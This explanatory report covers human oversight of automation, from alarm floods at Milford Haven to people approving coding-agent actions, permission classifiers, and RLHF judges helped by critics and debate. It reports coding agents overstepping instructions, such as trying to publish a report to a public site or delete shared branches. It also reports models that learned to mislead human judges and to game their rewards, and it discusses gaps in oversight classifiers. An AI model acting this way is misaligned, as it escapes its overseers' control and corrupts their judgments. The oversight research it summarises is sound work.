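Having people watch the system is not enough. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making them write down readings does not guarantee attention, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working.

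Bainbridge's most important point for AI is that if a company uses a computer because human judgment is not good enough, a person who has to work out which of the computer's decisions to reject has an "impossible task". At best, the person can check whether the decisions look acceptable in general. If someone has to check the details, she argues, the computer must use methods that this person can follow and work slowly enough for them to do so, even if other methods would be more efficient.

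Bainbridge argues from observations and other people's studies, and does not measure how much skill any group of operators lost. Milford Haven fits only part of her argument, because the operators had five hours to learn about the state of the plant and had too many signals rather than too few. But her warning about displays fits well. She points out that a display that is ideal for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones as they develop, and that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

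She proposes letting operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or training them on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators should practise general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. Operators of very reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience from their ordinary work.

Some companies now give operators short decision exercises adapted from military training, sometimes for an hour at the start of a shift. Hand reports that these exercises have helped maintain skills and reveal gaps in knowledge, but cites no comparison with operators who did not do them. Such training also cannot make up for fatigue. The Center for Operator Performance found that operators' error rates stayed level for eight consecutive days of work and doubled on the ninth.

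More recently, *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a logistic regression and a Bayesian network to find which aspects of control-room operators' behaviour predict a correct response to an alarm. It found some that a plant could monitor in real time, so that it could offer operators support before a response fails. That support might not improve the response, since a behaviour can predict failure without causing it.

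### Removing and ranking alarms

A plant can reduce its alarms in several ways. It can suppress an alarm until a pump has run for ten seconds, which avoids warnings about a normal start. It can add a margin around a limit, so a reading that hovers near the limit does not trigger the same alarm repeatedly. Or it can show some alarms only in certain states, such as normal running or shutdown.

Many alarms could be removed. Stanton and colleagues cite a study of a fertiliser plant in which only 7 percent of alarms led an operator to act. But operators also use alarms to follow what the plant is doing, so an alarm that calls for no action can still help them understand the next one.

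The older evidence they review is discouraging. In one experiment, a new system cut the number of alarms by 80 percent and coloured the rest by importance. Operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control, which pointed to a higher workload. The experimenters suggested that this might reflect more thorough diagnosis. Another study found that logical alarm reduction did not improve performance.

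A simulator test reported in 2021 gave a partly better result. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes how 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant had to deal with the failure of a large compressor. While they were isolating the plant, a valve they had tried to close stayed open, although the display showed it as closed. This was the reverse of the fault at Milford Haven. Each operator ran four scenarios in random order, with either about 250 alarms or about five, and with or without an automatic system that carried out most of the emergency steps.

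With only five alarms, operators reported a much lower workload, but the plant flared about the same amount of gas. The researchers counted flaring from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve, so quicker diagnosis should have reduced it. However, the test was small, and the operators knew in advance that some valve would fail.

The main objection to filtering is that it can hide the one alarm that matters. A filter suppresses alarms classed as irrelevant to the current state of the plant, and in an accident its information about that state may be wrong. If a filter at Milford Haven had relied on the valve's displayed position, it could have suppressed warnings as if liquid were flowing out normally.

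Ranking is safer in this respect, because low-priority alarms stay on the list. But operators under pressure spend less time on those alarms, so if a designer has ranked an important one too low, they may not deal with it until it is too late. Before any ranking, HSE asks whether something should have an alarm at all. Under its guidance, every alarm should be useful, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out.

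### Showing the whole plant

An overview display can organise alarms without removing them. Most modern control rooms list alarms chronologically, so during an alarm flood they scroll off the screen faster than anyone can read them. Older wall panels had a fixed light for each alarm, which at least showed where in the plant a problem was.

Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* reports a trial with 45 experienced operators from four of the South African company Sasol's plants. They handled simulated alarm floods that averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, close to each operator's share at Milford Haven. Only about 30 alarms in a scenario were distinct, and the rest were repeats.

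The researchers compared an ordinary alarm list with two displays that added an overview of the plant, one arranged by equipment and one that also showed when each alarm had occurred. They taught operators to find the affected area in the overview, limit the list to that area and look for a pattern. The more effectively operators used this strategy, the better they understood the situation with every display, and the strategy helped more with the time-based overview than with the ordinary list.

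Despite two hours of training, many operators went back to their usual habits and used even the new displays as plain lists. Some thought they were doing better because they were aware of fewer alarms and did not know what they had missed. Their training had included no feedback on their results. An overseer can thus feel more in control while catching a smaller share of problems, so organisations that choose a display by asking users which feels best may choose badly.

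When Sasol installed the time-based version of the new display in a control room for three months, half of the operators at one console and all of those at the other chose it over the old display. An earlier industry study that Buddaraju cites found that a better interface cut the time operators needed to deal with leaks, power failures and similar events by 41 percent.

None of these trials tested the exact problem at Milford Haven, where the display was wrong about the valve. An overview based on a false reading repeats the error, so it helps only if it also shows independent evidence, such as the flow into and out of a vessel, that lets an operator see the contradiction.

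### Automatic responses and shutdown

In the Canadian simulator test, automating the emergency steps worked better than reducing alarms. It cut the operator's actions from about 120 to about eight, and workload and flaring fell. The operators had used this automation at their plant for years, so they knew it far better than the new alarm system.

This kind of automation is compatible with Bainbridge's argument. It takes over well-understood steps during an emergency, which gives the operator time to look for unexpected faults. She cites flight-simulator research in which pilots controlled the aircraft better with an autopilot when they were busy, but better by hand when the task was simple. She also warns that operators must know which tasks the computer is doing and how. Otherwise, a task may go undone because the operator wrongly assumes the computer is handling it.

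Some failures develop too quickly for even a well-supported operator to respond. HSE's official report on Milford Haven concluded that the safety of a plant should not ultimately depend on an operator's response to an alarm. Bainbridge had reached a similar view in 1983. She recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and reliable automatic protection against failures that develop within seconds, however much it costs. She argued that if such protection is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

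A shutdown system can also fail if it depends on the same faulty information as the operator. Bainbridge advises checking the effects of people's actions where possible, rather than whether they followed a set sequence of steps. For a vessel, this could mean an independent sensor that stops the inflow when the liquid gets too high. It would work without information about whether the outlet valve was open, even if the operators were busy with hundreds of other alarms.

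Automatic shutdown has drawbacks. The sudden changes in pressure and temperature during a shutdown raise the risk of a leak. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot be shut down. Unnecessary shutdowns also lose production and give people a reason to switch the protection off. Stanton and colleagues cite a report that people regularly disabled warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and industrial plants, in situations where lives could be at risk.

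Some safety functions still depend on an operator's response. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers plants with such functions and refers them to the standard for automatic safety systems as well as the one for alarms. These plants need evidence that the operator can respond correctly in the time available, including when many other things are going wrong.

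## People who approve the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software. Like other AI agents, it carries out a task over many steps, using tools and changing files or other systems. The programmer who supervises it has to approve or reject individual actions while it works, then judge the finished code. Experiments in 2026 found that people often fail at both.

### How an agent asks for permission

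Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the steps. Some steps are commands that delete files, install software or send data elsewhere. Under manual approval, the agent stops and shows the user such a command before running it. The user can approve it, reject it or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind.

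To answer well, the user has to know what the command will do and whether it fits the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

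Approval prompts may not help users much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show commands rather than their effects on files. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains. Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the study's 290 reports. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information.

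For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

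Many people therefore turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with no permission checks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that the only alternative commercial agents offer is often an AI reviewer that users have little or no control over.

Anthropic's AI reviewer is a classifier, a model that reads a proposed action and either allows or blocks it. Reading files and editing files within the project need no check. For other actions, a quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row,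 or 20 in a session, the user has to decide instead. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Before that change, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

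The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It caught 800 that the testers approved, while they caught only six that it allowed. The other numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
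| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the classifier raises the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. This is partly because people caught few dangerous commands overall, but they also caught a smaller share of those the classifier missed (6 of 116, or 5 percent) than of those it caught (137 of 937, or 15 percent). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. People and the classifier probably mistake some of the same dangerous commands for harmless ones. A second opinion adds little if it is wrong in the same cases, which was also a weakness of rating agencies that used similar models.

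People's catch rate also fell, from about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed level. Fatigue may explain the drop, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The drop can account for only a small part of the misses, because people missed about 83 percent even early in a session.

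Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had no stake in the code. A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably check more carefully. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic does not report false alarms for this experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Earlier tests of the classifier, which Anthropic describes separately, give some idea of the trade-off:

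| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real cases of overstepping missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. The first column covers 10,000 actions from employees' work, and the second only 52 cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

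Evidence from real use supports the experiment's finding but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work. In a test by the AI safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12 percent of synthetic attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

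### When people catch more

People can do better than a catch rate of 13.6 percent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved each action separately blocked 59.6 percent of these unrequested actions.

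Several differences could explain the higher figure. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones. Refusing a lounge pass is also partly a matter of taste. The two catch rates don't measure quite the same ability.

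In a second group, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions automatically and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that overstepped. Users in this group blocked 53.9 percent of the overstepping actions, no more than users who had to answer all 18 prompts, so reducing the number of prompts did not help in such a short session. They usefully allowed the three necessary actions that the model had flagged, but they also approved almost half of the seven that overstepped.

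A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and most of the unwanted actions that went ahead did so because the user approved them when asked. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully random.

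### Finished code with a hidden fault

A coding agent can produce a wrong program even if every action it took was safe. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people notice such errors. The researchers gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming six short tasks to complete with a coding agent.

The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, and in two it had an error that made the supplied tests fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, a fault in finished work that no available check or warning reveals. This code passed the supplied tests but broke one of the requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

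In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got:

| Step | Cases |
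|---|---|
| Worked on a task with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects in less targeted ways, one by reading the code. Most people did check, but many did not know what to look for. In 23 cases they made a general check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, the evidence was on the screen but they did not understand it.

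Reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide, and were higher on the tasks where they caught the defect. An organisation deciding which approvals to review again might therefore learn more by asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked than how sure they are.

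Python skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People who caught a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, but part of that time presumably went into fixing the defect.

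A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the tests had failed, but 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this result is tentative. Feedback may have had a longer effect. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, although practice with the tasks could also have contributed.

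The tasks were short and the researchers chose the faults, so 39 percent is not an estimate for professional software. Success ranged from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest. Still, a permission classifier could not have helped with any of the tasks, because saving a file with a mistake in its refund calculation is not a dangerous action.

### Why better AI weakens the motive to check

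People may also check too little because it isn't worth their while. A check costs effort whether or not there is an error, so for someone who cares only about costs and benefits, it pays if

chance of an error × cost of missing it > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes 20 seconds of a programmer's time, worth €0.30, and always finds the error if there is one. Missing an error would cost the programmer €300 in extra work and embarrassment, and the company €30,000.

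| Agent's error rate | Programmer's expected gain from checking | Company's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | €1.50 | €150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | €0.30 | €30 |
| 1 in 5,000 | €0.06 | €6 |

At one error in 1,000, the programmer just breaks even by checking. At one in 5,000, it makes sense for the programmer to stop checking, although each check is still worth €6 to the company. A programmer who catches few of the errors has even less reason to check. With the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a check would gain the programmer only about €0.20 at one error in 200, which is less than the check costs.

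Bastani and Cachon, two Wharton business professors, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their conclusion that a company may rationally delay better AI, stop paying for oversight and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Oversight costs less when the AI is predictably weak at certain tasks, because people know where to look. According to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also expects quicker or easier inspection to help.

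Paying people for accurate results is an expensive way to restore the motive. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rare. With a simple reward for each correct result, this amount grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. It may grow more slowly under more elaborate payment rules.

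They propose planting errors on purpose and paying a bonus for each one that the reviewer corrects. In a simple version of their model, a reviewer who makes an effort *e* between 0 and 1 finds a share *e* of the errors, at a personal cost of *e*²/2. Here is what it would take, in euros per task, to get the reviewer to find half of them:

| AI's error rate | Reward for each correct result | Average cost of bonuses for planted errors |
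|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | €50 | €0.25 |
| 0.1 percent | €500 | €0.25 |

The last column assumes planted errors in 2 percent of tasks and a bonus of €25. The reward for correct results costs so much because it mostly pays the reviewer for work the AI would have got right anyway. The bonus pays only for finding errors, and its cost does not depend on how good the AI is.

The model leaves out professional pride and the wish not to let colleagues down, which probably keep many programmers checking without a bonus. Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them and ignore everything else. Anthropic's experiment shows that a dangerous command can be planted safely by changing only the text of the prompt. But if alertness fades as quickly after a planted error as it seemed to after a failed test, organisations may need to plant them often.

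### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 14*), those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

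These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Most systems on the market before those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A coding agent for ordinary software work is probably not a high-risk system, but the evidence about its users is relevant to systems that are.

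That evidence suggests an organisation could provide everything on the list and still have poor oversight. Anthropic's testers could reject any command, yet they approved 86 percent of the dangerous ones. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants knew the tests were incomplete, and many still handed in faulty code with high confidence. Telling people about automation bias may therefore do little to reduce it. Requiring approval from two people helps most if they make different mistakes, and the overlap between the mistakes of Anthropic's testers and those of its classifier suggests that they may not.

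*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce risk. A permission prompt gives a programmer the power to stop an action, but it does not ensure that they understand the command or are still paying attention after 50 prompts. The incentive problem can also weaken their intention to look for risks.

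Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of faults that overseers must catch. Sterz and colleagues report that some critics want evidence that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them to do it. One way to get this evidence would be to plant faults for reviewers to find, provided the test also counts false alarms.

### Helping overseers stay alert

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users must judge whether each step is safe while also trying to finish a task, and the agent produces plans and results faster than anyone can read them. People respond by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time, they may also lose skills, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

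Their proposals cover both the design of the agent and the organisation of the work:

| Problem | Proposed support |
|---|---|
| Approving risky steps by habit | Require explicit verification before a consequential action, and offer alternatives |
| Too many small decisions | Let the agent finish a unit of work, then review the changes as a batch |
| Time spent on routine checks | Have software check whatever needs no human judgment |
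| Following the agent's opinion | Have overseers record their own view before they see the agent's |
| Attention that fades unnoticed | Plant known errors, and respond to misses with a break, a change of task or training |
| Long sessions | Set breaks, rotate tasks and share long jobs between people |
| Benefiting from approval | Give oversight to someone who does not gain from the agent's output |

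The last proposal directly addresses a programmer's incentive to approve actions to meet a deadline, because the separate reviewer has no output targets. But that reviewer needs time to learn what the programmer asked for. Breaks are easier to introduce but would not be enough alone, because people in Anthropic's experiment caught only 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs that reviewers have stopped paying attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers may also satisfy the measure without paying attention, for example by waiting before they click.

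If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals may also teach future agents to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, because users approve these more readily.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent acts and expects them to authorise it. The finding that experience with agents did not help people catch silent defects also counts against easy adaptation. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem, but people often don't read explanations closely, and explanations can make them trust wrong answers. These replies are reasonable, but the proposals come mostly from research on other kinds of automation, so it is still uncertain how well they work for coding agents, separately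 or together.

### Plans, classifiers and rare prompts

With batch review and plan approval, people make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of individual permission requests but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the proposed work, and the user can still change direction with little effort.

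The 39 percent does not measure how often users catch faulty plans, though. Many users probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and nobody has counted how many rejected plans were faulty or how many faulty plans users accepted. Most individual permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate for them is partly justified. The difference between the rates shows that people engage more with plans, but not that they judge them well.

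An agent can also depart from its plan. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. Someone reviewing the plan beforehand would have had no reason to expect this step, so plan approval works best when something also checks the agent's actions.

A classifier is well suited to that job because it does not get tired, but in Anthropic's experiment it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and people caught few of those. If thousands of programmers rely on the same classifier, someone who finds a kind of dangerous command it misses could exploit that gap against many of them.

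Combining a classifier with occasional prompts would let people concentrate on the doubtful cases. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, a classifier that flags 89 percent of the dangerous actions and 0.4 percent of the harmless ones will flag about 49 actions, nine of them dangerous. People who review only these will find a dangerous action in almost one prompt out of five, instead of one in 1,000 if they reviewed every action.

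This arrangement can catch fewer dangerous actions if the person can overrule the classifier with a click. If users approved 46 percent of the dangerous actions it flagged, the rate at which Yan's participants approved overreach, the overall catch rate would fall from 89 to about 48 percent. Some actions therefore need a limit that a click can't override. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

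For high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. This seems at odds with its own experiment, but a rare and clearly marked prompt may get more attention than one of dozens. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. They may overestimate how carefully they check, and closer reading does not guarantee a better decision.

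Salerno and colleagues recommend prompts that state whether an action can be reversed and let users reject a whole approach, not just one command. Otherwise, if a user rejects one command for deleting a folder, the agent can try another. None of these studies measured how many dangerous actions programmers would catch with such prompts on their own systems. Backups and a sandbox, an isolated area that the agent cannot leave, can limit the damage even when the programmer approves the wrong command.

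## Human judges who use AI to assess AI answers

When a developer uses a judge's wrong verdict to train a model, the model may repeat the mistake in its answers to everyone. This can do wider harm than a programmer approving a bad command, which usually damages one project.

A common way to train on human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate any answer. The developer then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

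Judges' unrelated mistakes largely cancel out, but shared mistakes don't. Suppose, as an example of selection for approval, that a question has a correct answer and a wrong one that includes impressive statistics, and 60 percent of judges prefer the wrong one. The reward model will score the wrong answer higher. Training for the highest score can then produce a model that gives the wrong answer almost every time, even though 40 percent of judges preferred the correct one.

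### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave the first clear demonstration that this can happen with ordinary training methods and real judges. They compared the answers of small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks:

- Reading: a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
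- Programming: a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on examples of their own.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to build a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

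| Before → after training | Reading, verdicts on the same task | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in judges' approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Catch rate | 59.0% → 34.9% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The models' answers barely became more correct in any of the three cases. In the first, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The catch rates cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so they didn't fall simply because the later mistakes were on harder questions.

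The judges put no less effort into checking the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes for both sets of reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a judge wrote. In one example, the program written before training passed 58 percent of the full set of tests and the one written after training passed 27 percent, but only the second passed all of the judge's own tests.

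When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, the models answered correctly more often and their wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than RLHF itself, caused the problem. The models were small and the time limits were short, and the researchers did not test whether more capable judges would have been misled less.

### A critic and a debate on the same question

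Developers could give judges more time, but an AI can also help them use the time they have. Suppose a judge has ten minutes to decide whether a retail chain's existing shops sold more in 2025 than in 2024. The evidence is somewhere in a 300-page report. An AI answers that they did, citing a rise in sales from €40 million to €44 million.

A critic is an AI that lists flaws in such an answer:

1. The critic makes two objections. The €44 million includes shops that the chain bought in March, according to page 212, and neither figure allows for inflation.
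2. The judge opens page 212 and finds that the new shops sold €6 million.
3. The existing shops therefore sold €38 million, less than the year before, so the answer is wrong.
4. The judge ignores the second objection, because the question did not ask about inflation.

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one:

1. The first AI argues that sales rose, and cites the two totals. The second argues that they fell, and cites the €6 million from the new shops.
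2. The first replies that the new shops replaced old ones that had closed, so their sales belong in the comparison.
3. The second quotes a sentence on page 88 which states that no shops closed in 2025.
4. The judge checks that sentence and decides that sales fell.

Both methods turn a question about 300 pages into one the judge can settle by checking a page or two. Debate also lets the first AI answer the objection, which helps when the critic is wrong. A developer can use either method during training by rewarding an AI whose answer survives the objections.

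### When critics help

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier research in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. But critics also invent problems, so a judge who believes every objection will raise more false alarms.

Elasky and colleagues then tested whether critics help AI judges that are weaker than the models they judge. The judge decided whether a proposed solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle was correct. Without a critic, it saw only the solution and the first model's defence of it. Adding a critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions.

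In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but anyone planning to use a critic could first test for both conditions on questions with known answers. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

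In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can prevent the kind of problem Wen and colleagues found. They trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. They then added a critic and rewarded it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's ability to recognise correct solutions stayed about the same, and the model's accuracy did not fall as it had without the critic.

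| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the known answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed 45 percent of the gap between an AI judge and a perfect one. It also prevented the later decline, which was more useful because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

This worked only when the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think that the players will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The limit also rules out some valid objections that need more than 150 words. No human judges took part, so it is unknown how people would respond to a critic trained in this way.

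### Debates with human judges

Experiments with human judges usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that the researchers assign at random, so the adviser is wrong half the time. The comparison is harsh because ordinary AI assistants are right more often than that, but it shows what happens when a judge depends on a persuasive adviser who may be wrong.

To create a gap in knowledge, two of the experiments let advisers read a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words but showed judges only the arguments and short quotations that software had verified. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human advisers, most of them from New York University's debating team, and in some sessions the AI model GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024)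 used only AI advisers.

The later experiments used topics on which judges already had beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of them. The AI advisers had relevant scientific sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 participants in total. The advisers, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden text, and their only advantage over the judges was greater knowledge and skill. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, so initial accuracy could be below 50 percent.

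| Share of correct verdicts | Without help | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% before debate, 61% before consultancy | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% before debate, 51% before consultancy | 49% | 58% |

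The 50 percent figure for Michael and colleagues is approximate, because nearly all their judges began undecided between the two answers. Michael and colleagues estimate that someone who had read the story would get about 92.5 percent right. Debate between people therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between those two figures, although judges saw an average of only 3.5 percent of the story.

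A dishonest adviser with no opponent can leave out the decisive passage. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts after consultancy with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had missed useful evidence. More skilled honest debaters should miss less, but dishonest ones would presumably improve too. GPT-4 did no better in debate than in consultancy, probably because it used the story poorly and was bad at defending wrong answers.

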